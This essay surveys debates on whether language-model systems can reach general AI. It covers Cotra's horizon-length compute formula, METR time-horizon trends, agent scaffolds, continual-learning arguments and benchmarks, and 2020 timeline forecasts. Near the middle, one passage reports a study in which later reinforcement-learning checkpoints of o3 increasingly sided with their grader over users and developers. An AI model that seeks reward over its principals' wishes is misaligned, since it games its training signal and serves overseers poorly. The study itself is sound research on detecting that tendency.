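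In March 2022, Richard Ngo told Daniel Filan in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* that one way to understand generality in intelligence is as the ability to act coherently over long periods, on tasks that take days, weeks or months rather than hours. He thought this ability was connected to coping with many environments and learning from few examples. A system can do a narrow job with memorised rules of thumb, but these aren't enough for a long task.

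Predicting text rewards planning to some extent, because people plan what they write. A model that can predict where an argument or a joke is heading will better predict the words that lead there. But training gives the model no practice at carrying out its own plan. At every position it continues text that somebody else wrote, and if it predicts the wrong token, it is still given the right one before predicting the next, so it never has to recover from a mistake. In use, it has to continue from its own output, including any errors.

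### How long until the feedback arrives?

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. She quantifies the problem of delayed feedback with the effective horizon length, which is how much experience a model has to go through, on average, before one can tell whether a small change to its weights made it better or worse. She measures it in subjective seconds. One subjective second is roughly as much reading, writing or acting as a person does in a second.

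The horizon can be as short as one token for text prediction, because the right answer comes immediately, but it could be years for running a company. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a 2025 post by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, quotes Cotra's explanation of what makes a horizon long: the model may rarely receive a score, an action's consequences may take time to appear, luck may affect the outcome, or the situations that matter most may rarely occur.

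Her formula is

training operations = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of separate lessons the model needs, with K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 in Cotra's worked example. Each lesson takes H seconds. Her central estimates for a transformative model were F = 10^16 and P = 3 × 10^14, so it would need about 6.5 × 10^14 lessons. The totals are:

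| Effective horizon | Training operations | Multiple of GPT-3's training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.5 × 10^30 | 21 million |
| 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 6.5 × 10^33 | 21 billion |
| 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 660 trillion |

The computing power required is proportional to the horizon length H, so a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times more. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later discussion of the idea, gives a technical reason to expect this. A longer horizon makes the estimate of how the weights should change noisier, and reducing the noise takes proportionally more samples.

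Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Her argument for a long horizon was that a transformative AI would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do, and ordinary training is far less efficient. DeepMind's StarCraft program practised for 400,000 subjective years, while human players take a few years to turn professional. Training would therefore have to produce a better learner, as natural selection did, and natural selection needs at least a generation to test each change.

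In 2020, training with even a one-hour horizon looked expensive. Cotra estimated that training a model of about 3 billion parameters to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can would take 2 × 10^25 operations, or $200 million. With a one-second horizon, the same formula gives about $60,000.

### Could a short horizon be enough?

Cotra also reported the main objection, that a model trained with a short horizon would be transformative anyway. People who expected transformative AI sooner than she did often held this view, and many of them pictured a scaled-up GPT-3. Some doubted that training compute rises in proportion to the horizon, or that the concept of a horizon made sense.

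She took this seriously, and her report contains some of the best arguments for it. She thought short-horizon models could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the paid work people do, including customer service and routine programming. Human judges can reward a step because they expect it to help later, much as adults praise small children for brushing their teeth. A model could also learn the short reasoning steps people use and chain them together to reach a long-term decision.

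A long task may also contain very little that must be learned from slow feedback. Cotra's example is a simulated body that earns a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 steps. Most of what it has to learn is how to move, which is complicated but gets quick feedback. It must also learn to go left, a single simple fact that takes 10,000 steps to test. If moving takes up a thousand times as much of the network as direction does, the average horizon is (1,000 × 1 + 1 × 10,000) / 1,001, or about 11 steps. She thought something like this had happened with OpenAI's program for the game Dota. The program had a horizon of about 2 minutes but beat people in games lasting about 20 minutes, mainly because it was so good at fast combat that its mediocre overall strategy didn't matter.

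Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) revisits these assumptions and finds both ends of the range implausible. Alexander considers the shortest horizon ruled out because AIs can already do most tasks that take people seconds, yet are not general AI. That conclusion is hasty, because Cotra's horizon describes how a model gets feedback in training rather than how long a task it can do afterward. By her figures, training a transformative model with a one-second horizon would take about 130 times as much computing power as Villalobos and colleagues projected for the largest training run of 2028, so nobody has tried it.

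His argument against horizons of years is better. Most human projects take less than a year or can be divided into parts that do. He wonders whether the average employee at an AI laboratory stays for a year. If not, a series of people who each work for months can finish a much longer project, and perhaps a series of models could too.

### A hundred steps in a row

Long tasks are also hard because errors accumulate. A model with 99% accuracy per step finishes a 50-step task about 60% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step finishes the 100-step task about 90% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, the more accurate model finishes about 37% of the time and the other almost never does.

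This calculation assumes that mistakes are never corrected. If the model that errs on 1% of steps notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and it finishes 100 steps about 90% of the time. If it fixes 99 out of 100, it can finish 1,000 steps about 90% of the time. People also rely on correcting their mistakes, since hardly anyone writes a thousand lines of code without making one.

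A model can't undo every mistake. It can restore a paragraph it deleted but can't take back an email, and in trying to fix an error it can break something that was fine. Its mistakes also may not be independent, because one misreading of the instructions can spoil every later step, and the model may check its work against the same misreading.

In early 2025, AI systems were poor at recovering when they got stuck. People usually do better on a hard task when they have more time, but AI Futures Project reported that extra time did not help an AI with a task beyond its abilities. The group recommended watching Claude play Pokémon, where the model spent hours wandering through levels that a person could finish in minutes, repeating things it had already done and getting caught in loops. This looked more like confusion about how to pursue a goal than a lack of attention.

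### A program around the model

One reply to the doubters was that the model doesn't need to have the goal, because an ordinary program can supply it. Leo Gao had worked out such a program in *Building AGI Using Language Models* in August 2020. Gao's example of a goal is to get as many paperclips as possible. The program works like this:

1. It keeps a description of the current situation, in plain language, and gives it to the model with a request for a list of things to do.
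2. For each option, it asks the model what would happen. One prompt might describe spending $100 on the cheapest paperclips on eBay and ask how many paperclips that would bring.
3. It explores many sequences of actions in this way with a tree search, then picks the action that leads to the most paperclips on average.
4. It has the model break the chosen action into smaller goals, and those into commands that a computer can run.
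5. It adds the results to the description, and from time to time has the model summarise the description and drop what no longer matters.

The language model only continues text. The program supplies the goal, the search and the record of past events. Like Byrnes, Ngo doubted that a network would easily learn tree search by itself. Gao presented the design as a thought experiment because GPT-3 was too poor at predicting what would happen in the world. The main assumption was that larger models would be much better at such predictions.

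Programmers tried the idea in the spring of 2023, using GPT-4. Weng (2023) described the general pattern that June. The model acts as the controller, breaks a large task into subgoals, and reviews its past actions to correct mistakes. The best-known programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, mostly didn't work. Some people found AutoGPT useful for market research, but it tended to stray from the task, repeat itself and leave things half finished.

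These failures are to be expected when each of many steps carries a chance of error. The program kept the goal in front of the model at every step, but it couldn't prevent the model's mistakes or make the model notice them. Later agents succeeded with an even simpler program, usually without tree search. It runs the model's commands, adds the results to the model's context and lets the model continue. The difference was the model, which developers now also trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. Gao's claim that a program can supply the goal held up, and so did the warning that everything depends on a better model.

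### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gave the debate a measure in March 2025 with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Its researchers had people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, most of them in software, and timed the people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that follows the results, explains the method. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve can be written as

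chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person takes, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls with length. In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on METR's results for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and only 25 minutes at 80%. Those two figures give a b of about 0.8. The same curve then gives GPT-5 a 98% chance on a one-minute task and a 26% chance on one that takes eight hours. So the horizon is not a point where the model suddenly stops working. It isn't the time the model spends either, because models often work much faster than people.

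The horizons grew quickly. AI Futures Project gives 80% horizons of one minute for GPT-4 and fifteen minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. The original study found that the length doubled about every seven months, or 3.3 times a year. Later estimates were shorter:

- Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought there was a reasonable case for an eight-hour horizon by that August, so even this was slower than it might have been.
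- METR (2026) brought in a revised set of tasks in January and calculated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set.
- Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, gives 3.6 months for METR's update of November 2026, or about ten times a year. Models such as GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

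On the January tasks, GPT-5's horizon was about three and a half hours, 55% longer than first reported. A 40-hour work week is about 11 times as long. By this measure, Ngo's standard of tasks that take days was close to being met four years after he described it, and tasks that take weeks or months were not far off if the trend continued. METR had chosen one month, or 167 working hours, as its milestone, partly because Ngo had argued that an AI that outperformed experts on month-long tasks could write large applications and make scientific discoveries.

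The pace also bears on Cotra's formula. Alexander puts the growth in training computing power at 3.6 times a year, while METR's January figures imply that horizons grew about 7 times a year. If the computing power required had risen in proportion to task length, horizons could not have grown so fast. Either better methods account for the difference, or the ability to do long tasks requires less computing power than the formula suggests. This evidence is only indirect, because METR's horizon and Cotra's are different quantities.

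AI Futures Project gives a reason to expect that extending the length of tasks an AI can complete will get even easier. A person who builds a company over twenty years works on one stage at a time and regroups when something goes wrong, using the same skills repeatedly. Once an AI can divide up a project and recover from setbacks, going from year-long tasks to 100,000-year tasks might take fewer new skills than going from one-second tasks to day-long tasks did.

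Most of this length depends on the model writing and acting as it goes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, estimates how long a task the model can handle when it must answer in a single token, without written reasoning. The estimate was about 19 minutes of human work, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. This figure is shaky because the available tests were too short for such a strong model, so the researchers added ten imaginary ones lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed the model would fail them all. Without these, the estimate was 150 minutes. Even 19 minutes of work in one step would be a lot for something that supposedly can't think ahead, though it is a tiny part of a working week.

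### How far to trust the trend

METR (2026) noted in March that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that a model's true horizon could easily be half or twice the estimate. Using other reasonable curves to estimate recent models' horizons would lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If a model had the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, its 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon. GPT-5's was 5.5 times as long, but the choice of curve may explain the difference. If both horizons changed by METR's maximum amounts, the ratio would fall to 1.8, so nobody can tell from these two numbers whether models fail long tasks for any reason other than mistakes accumulating at a steady rate.

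In late 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons were much less certain, and counting people's failed attempts made them 28% to 47% longer. People's patience also affects the results. By METR's formal definition, the people in its original study had a time horizon of only about an hour, because they tended to give up.

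In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questioned whether multiplying a task's length by the same factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. In data on 26 AIs, tasks that took people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the AIs as tasks that took 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. That makes some of the early growth in time horizons less impressive, but the later growth came in the harder part of the range.

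A more serious problem is that METR's tasks mostly have answers that a program can check. In the August version of its web page, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of these tasks was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can evidently keep working for the equivalent of a week when it can check whether each part works, and still make poor choices about what is worth doing.

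Results from ordinary work support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google had published about tasks inside the companies. For the best models of September, the trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while the companies' data gave about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a separate index of general ability, so it is not a METR measurement, and he discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Comparing the same models on both sides reduces the gap to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, which is still too large for METR's margins of error to explain. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch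 AI expects of its employees.

These findings limit the scope of METR's more than they contradict them. Real work often comes with vague instructions and background that only colleagues know, and a task that takes an employee ten minutes may depend on months of experience in the job. The doubt about long tasks has therefore narrowed since 2020. Length alone no longer stops these systems, at least on tasks of up to about a week, but they often fail when a long task also has unclear criteria for success.

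### Eleven days on Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and until 2026 it was about 535,000 lines of code in a programming language called Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, rewrote it in another language, Rust, in 11 days.

The early agents of 2023 could not have come close to doing this work. If Claude had left one mistake uncorrected in every thousand lines, the new version would have contained over 500, so the work was only possible with constant checking and repair. The job was also very suitable for an AI. The old program already defined what the new one should do, so nobody had to decide what Bun should be for, and Claude could check its work against the original. The work also divided into many smaller pieces.

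The rewrite is strong evidence that an AI system can keep to a goal through a project of this size. It is weaker evidence that the model can do so alone, because the engineer could notice and correct any drift. The more often the engineer had to do this, the weaker that evidence is.

### Goals that outlast a reply

In a system like Gao's, the goal lasts as long as the program keeps including it in the model's input. This is enough for most practical purposes. A company that wants an agent to work on something for a month can store the instruction in a file, and the goal will still be there after any number of replies unless somebody deletes the file.

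Safety researchers were more concerned about goals that nobody had written down. A model's weights are the same in every conversation, so a preference trained into them will appear each time, even if the model remembers nothing from earlier conversations. Text prediction gives little reason to expect one strong preference, because the model has to continue the words of people who want different things. Reinforcement learning might produce one, because it repeatedly rewards the same model for doing whatever scores well.

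Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They then trained each version to believe that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it did. Later versions favoured the grader more. The reinforcement learning had apparently strengthened a tendency to please whatever gives out the reward, as well as the skills that earned it.

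This is some evidence against the view that systems built on language models can't have lasting aims of their own. A consistent preference that carries over to new situations guides behavior partly as a goal would. But a model can side with its grader in each task without any plan connecting the tasks, and the experiment did not show a model working towards higher scores over days or giving up reward now to gain more later. The versions tested also differed from the public o3, which had safety training. And because the preference grew during reinforcement learning, the result is not evidence that a larger text predictor would have developed it without that training.

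## Can a model whose weights are fixed keep learning?

A company can keep an AI agent on one job for a month by storing the goal in a file, but the agent may be no better at the job on the last day than on the first. In that time, a human employee would have learned the customers' habits, the software's quirks and the boss's preferences. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models lack this ability because of how their two kinds of memory work.

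A model's weights normally stay fixed until the developer trains it again. The context window, about 1,500 words in GPT-3, holds only the current conversation, and the model keeps nothing from it afterwards. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on its weights, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Many researchers see the inability to keep learning as a big obstacle to general AI, and some see it as the biggest.

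### One good explanation

Steven Byrnes made this objection in 2020, in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, and considered it more serious than his point about the fixed number of layers. His example was quantum capacitance, a concept from the physics of electronics. A person who first meets it is confused, reads a couple of descriptions, finds a way to picture it, and can then use it and build on it permanently. Byrnes thought people need so few examples because the textbook's analogies show them which familiar ideas to combine, and because they can use the rest of what they know about physics to rule out most of the wrong combinations.

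He was confident that a future GPT would learn to use the term properly if its training data contained a lot of text about it. He doubted that a single good explanation in the data would be enough, and he doubted even more that the model could invent the concept. He conceded that a model can adapt quickly and flexibly to text in its context window, but he thought that this, like a scratchpad, would be of limited help. He suggested one workaround, in which a person would write 20 paragraphs that relied on each glimmer of insight the model had, fine-tune the model on them, and then try to elicit the next insight.

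A commenter suggested a stronger version of the argument, based on Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian learner starts with many hypotheses and shifts its belief towards those that best predict the evidence. The closer a learner is to this ideal, the fewer examples it needs. For problems like Byrnes's, the hypotheses are models of how the evidence came about, so an efficient learner would master the general skill of building such models and then build new ones easily. The commenter thought that a GPT has to learn each model separately, with more effort, but was least sure of this step and said that analysis or simulation could test it.

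That step looks weaker now that large models have learned to follow flipped labels and add in base 9 from a few examples in the prompt. Training evidently gives them some general skill at learning. But they lose what they learn this way when the context ends, so Byrnes's complaint that new ideas don't last still applies.

### Storing lessons outside the weights

One answer is that the weights don't have to change. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to flight, since engineers built aeroplanes without working out how to flap wings. Developers have tried several ways to carry information forward:

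- A longer context window keeps the exact words of everything so far. Some models now accept over a million tokens, about 500 times as many as GPT-3. But the window still fills up eventually, and models use information less reliably when the context is very long.
- Notes and files keep what the model chose to write down, and a program adds them to later conversations. The model is no more skilled than before, and it can't benefit from anything that it failed to notice or couldn't put into words.
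- Retrieval keeps past conversations or documents in a database, and a program searches it for passages relevant to the current task. There is practically no limit on size, but the model sees only what the search finds. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that finding the right text doesn't guarantee better behaviour.
- Periodic retraining does change the weights. It happens on the developer's schedule, however, with data that the developer selects, so what one customer taught the model last Tuesday probably won't be included.

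A commenter on a later post by Byrnes suggested treating the succession of models, from Claude 3.5 to Claude 4 and so on, as the learner. Users complained about some kinds of answer, developers adjusted the training, and the next model gave fewer of them. This is a kind of learning from experience, but it is slow, requires many people at a company, and does little to help an agent learn how one particular office works.

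### The saxophone lesson

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gave language models' lack of continual learning as his main reason for expecting general AI later than many of his guests did. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get the models to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, which ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten.

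It bothered him more that the results didn't improve from one session to the next. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad and he rewrote them. After about four paragraphs it began to make good suggestions, but by the next session it had lost everything it had picked up about his style.

Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes on what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, has to read the notes and play Charlie Parker. No student will learn to play this way, however good the notes get. Patel thought written summaries work better in programming, where most of what matters is already text. Even there, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary of the session left out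 the reason for it.

The comparison is a little unfair, because physical skills are especially hard to teach through notes. A preference for short sentences is much easier to write down than how to blow into a saxophone. But Patel's human editors also improved by noticing many small things about his audience, and it isn't obvious that they could have listed them all.

Patel guessed that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected enormous effects once that happened, because copies of the model doing different jobs could pool what they learned.

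Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that reinforcement learning could work much like learning on the job. People adjust when they notice that something went well or badly, and a model could do the same. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He thought that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that companies didn't offer it as a convenient feature. He also argued that programming agents did worse than people who had only three hours, so something other than a lack of experience was holding the agents back. This last point was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because an agent that can finish a week's work is more likely to be limited by not knowing what a colleague would have learned over six months.

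Greenblatt also argued that if a model could learn as efficiently as a person with the same amount of computation, developers could make it vastly superhuman almost at once. He estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, which is roughly what GPT-3's training took. He expected training runs of 10^27 operations soon, enough for over 3,000 lifetimes. He expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as a person.

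A co-writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, also expected automated research to come first and speed up the solution, and gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028. In the scenario, developers fine-tune the model weekly at first and later daily, using more and more data from its own work.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel noted that companies were paying for environments that taught models to use web browsers and Excel. Patel argued that this training was pointless if models would soon learn such skills on the job, and that general AI was not close if they wouldn't. But the training could also be worthwhile if it produced models good enough at research to help solve continual learning. Patel expected some laboratory to release a first version of continual learning in 2026, but thought that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

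### Linear algebra from a textbook

Byrnes returned to the question in 2026 with *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He asks readers to imagine a program that starts with random weights and learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. Somebody trains a transformer to imitate the program's whole history, then freezes the transformer's weights. To keep imitating the program, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of a very long series of weight changes without changing its own weights. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice.

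As a counterexample, one reader cited an experiment in which a transformer trained on the history of a learning program improved faster than the program had. Byrnes answered that the transformer had probably seen how the history ended. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game boss may then need only two, but they have learned how to beat the boss, not how to learn. A fair test would cut the history off before the program got good and see whether the transformer kept improving past that point. The reader agreed that the graph in question didn't show this.

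Another thought experiment is closer to quantum capacitance. Suppose developers remove linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training data, along with everything that depends on it, and then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Each sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar idea to another, and the model has only one pass through its layers to make sense of them before it writes the next token.

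A student would be just as lost on the first day. But studying changes her brain, and after some weeks she understands the same sentence. According to Byrnes, her notes matter much less than this change. If she could send them back to herself on the first day, she would still have weeks of learning ahead.

The most persistent critic in the comments agreed that current models would fail this test. But he thought later ones could plausibly write explanations suited to themselves, for instance by describing a matrix in terms of something they already know. Reinforcement learning could reward them for this and for trying another explanation when one doesn't work. Byrnes replied that good textbooks already contain such explanations. The critic also argued that AI might automate AI research without ever learning a subject as deep as linear algebra from scratch, because existing fields supply most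 of the concepts it would need.

Byrnes says that nobody has run the experiment, so the evidence is indirect. To support his view, he points out that companies spend billions of dollars on training data, and that models do worst with complicated private software unlike anything on the internet. The evidence against his view includes Gemini learning to translate Kalamang from a grammar book and other materials in its context, since a language is also a large system of parts that explain one another. But Gemini already knew what verbs and plurals were, so it had fewer layers of new ideas to learn than someone new to eigenvectors. The recent mathematical proofs don't settle the question either, because they relied mostly on concepts that were in the training data.

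### Tests of learning on the job

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) measures how much AI agents improve with experience. It gives them long series of related problems in six areas, including sales forecasting, poker and software. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a product-review database with obscure labels and inconsistent units. Prices, for example, are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores more for using fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the tables get new names, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

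A strong model might do well on all this without learning anything. The researchers therefore ran each system twice, once with its memory and once starting afresh on every problem, and calculated

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

For example, a system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. These are some of the results, with the average cost of a run:

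| Model and type of memory | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, everything kept in context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| GPT-5.4, retrieval with a program called Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4, everything kept in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, everything kept in context | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
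| GPT-5.4, a "playbook" updated after each problem | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in the context beats systems built to manage memory. This is clearly true of the playbook and of GPT-5.4's notepad. It is less clear for retrieval, because GPT-5.4 gained the same amount at the same cost with retrieval as with the full context, although its overall score was higher with the full context. Many of the differences are also within the margins of error of about 3 to 9 points. A more capable model wasn't necessarily a better learner, since Opus 4.7 gained no more than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6.

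Agents often settled on a wrong belief early and kept it even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. The best system learned quickly in sales forecasting but hardly at all in poker, software or medical studies. The 25% gain somewhat understates its learning, because the maximum isn't always achievable. In one series, the agent has to map radio transmitters over 90 scans. Several transmitters hardly ever transmit before scan 61, but the scoring counts them from the start, so even a perfect learner would lose points.

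*CL-bench* (2026), a separate test with a similar name, is closer to Byrnes's 2020 example. Experts wrote 500 texts containing knowledge that models would not have seen in training, and 1,899 tasks that depend on it. The best model at the time, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. The texts average only about 10,000 tokens, so storage wasn't the problem. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or its text, and found that twelve methods for making better use of the context did little better than supplying the whole text. GPT-5.1 is several versions behind the models of late 2026, so the score is better evidence of how hard it is to learn from one explanation than of what AI can do now.

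*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) has 120 tasks based on work from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels that build on one another. In one task, an engineer's assistant decides which bug fixes a chip needs, adapts and tests them, and then writes warnings for customers who own older chips. To reach the next level, an agent has to meet every criterion on a checklist, which often has 25 or more. The agent keeps its notes from one task to the next, but its weights don't change.

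The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 286 levels (47.7%) and finished 28 tasks (23.3%). Levels that an agent never reaches count as failures. Each of the other 92 tasks ended with one failed level, so the system attempted 378 levels and passed 76% of them. Unlike Asawa and colleagues' measure of gain, this score doesn't subtract what the model could do with no memory, so a high score could come from skill that the model already had. The most direct sign of learning is a modest improvement when agents could read feedback on a failed attempt and try once more, which raised the typical system's share of levels passed by 5.3 percentage points.

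### Changing the weights in use

Neither *Continual Learning Exam* nor Asawa and colleagues tested a system that changes its weights as it works, which Byrnes thinks real learning requires. Changing the weights can cause catastrophic forgetting. Researchers showed in 1989 that when a network learns one task after another, learning a new task can overwrite what it knew before. An agent would also need a way to turn a messy day of work into useful training examples, and to tell which of its actions had been mistakes.

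Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes the changes smaller and cheaper. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. A layer might contain a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, or 100 million numbers. The adapter represents the change to that grid as the product of two thin grids, one of 10,000 by 8 and one of 8 by 10,000. Together they have 160,000 numbers, 0.16% as many as the original grid, so a company could afford to store a separate adapter for each customer.

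In February 2026 the company Sakana AI introduced Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network produces an adapter for a document immediately, without the usual training. A commenter on Byrnes's post saw this as a sign that language models were catching up with people at continual learning. Byrnes liked the idea but didn't count it as real continual learning. He makes the stronger claim that a closed group of language models can't invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. Another commenter suggested that current adapters are probably too small to hold a whole new field, but that much larger ones might be able to. Even with larger adapters, the models would still have to come up with the new ideas.

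### How long would a new method take?

If Byrnes is right, general AI needs a kind of learning that language models don't have. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that needing new methods wouldn't put general AI far off, though he doesn't discuss continual learning.

Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb for estimating how long something will last when there is little other evidence. Under this rule, a situation that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *a* / (*a* + *t*) of lasting at least *t* more. Transformers appeared nine years ago, and Alexander judges that nothing equally important has replaced them. The rule therefore gives a 50% chance that the next advance of that size will arrive within nine years (1 − 9/18) and a 25% chance that it will arrive within three (1 − 9/12). For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates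 to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years.

He adds that a new method could spread quickly, because companies already have the computing power they lacked when transformers were new. They have little reason to look for one while language models keep improving, but if progress stopped, they would try all the ideas they had put aside.

The calculation depends heavily on how big an advance continual learning would be. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes chain of thought, from 2024. If continual learning is a step of that size, as Greenblatt's reply to Patel suggests, the rule gives a 25% chance within eight months. If it is as big a step as the invention of neural networks in the 1950s, reaching the same chance takes more than twenty years.

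## How likely did insiders think it was, and what changed their minds?

Alexander's rule of thumb had already come up in August 2020, when 14 people on LessWrong forecast when human-level AI would arrive. One of them, datscilly, counted from 1956, the year of a well-known AI conference at Dartmouth College. After 64 years without human-level AI, the rule gave a 25% chance of reaching it within another 21 years, 50% within 64 years (by 2084) and 75% within 192. But if the machine learning of 2020 could be scaled up to human-level AI, datscilly gave a 50% chance that it would arrive between 2028 and 2045. Much of the disagreement in the thread was about how likely those methods were to scale that far.

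Each participant drew a probability curve with a tool called Elicit. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, a summary by one of the organisers, combined the 14 curves, weighting them by readers' votes. The combined curve had a median of June 2047 but peaked in November 2033. Several people had drawn a hump over the next 10 to 15 years, in case current methods were enough, and a long tail after it in case they weren't. The earliest individual median was June 2030, and the latest was after 2100.

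### How likely were existing methods to be enough?

Ethan Perez gave a 25% chance that existing techniques would lead to general AI. In that case, he estimated that human-level language would take 1.5 to 4.5 years, vision 2 to 6 more, and acting in the world up to 6 more. Counting from August 2020, his estimates put general AI between 2024 and 2037, and the three middle estimates add up to 8.5 years, or 2029. He thought developers could make GPT-3 about a thousand times larger before communication between chips became a serious obstacle. The other 75% of his forecast assumed that general AI would need several fundamental breakthroughs. He thought these were hard to predict, so he spread most of that probability evenly over the rest of the century and left 15% for after 2100.

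The tool calculated Perez's overall median as 2046. His written figures imply a median of about 2054, when the 25% from existing techniques by 2037 and the 0.75% a year from breakthroughs add up to 50%. Perez later noticed that the tool had smoothed his curve in a way he hadn't intended. A difference of a few years between two of these medians therefore doesn't mean much.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave existing techniques a 30% chance of leading to general AI, reasoned from how much computing power it would need. He expected general AI within about five years if five more orders of magnitude were enough, but thought it would have to wait for new ideas if it took more than seven. Anything in between would require a huge project. He first treated this middle case as a narrow possibility, then conceded that it was about as likely as the early one. His median date was about 2035. Five orders of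 magnitude above GPT-3 is about 3 × 10^28 operations, a level Villalobos and colleagues later projected for around 2028, so five years was too short if he meant raw computing power.

Ben Pace, another of the organisers, first gave a 10% chance that current methods would lead to general AI and a 30% chance that humanity would agree to hold off until researchers knew how to make AI safe. A reader called the 30% wildly optimistic. In his second attempt, Pace gave a 20% chance that current work would lead directly to general AI within 15 years. He gave a further 55% chance that general AI would arrive between 2035 and 2070, after new insights and some engineering projects comparable to the Manhattan Project.

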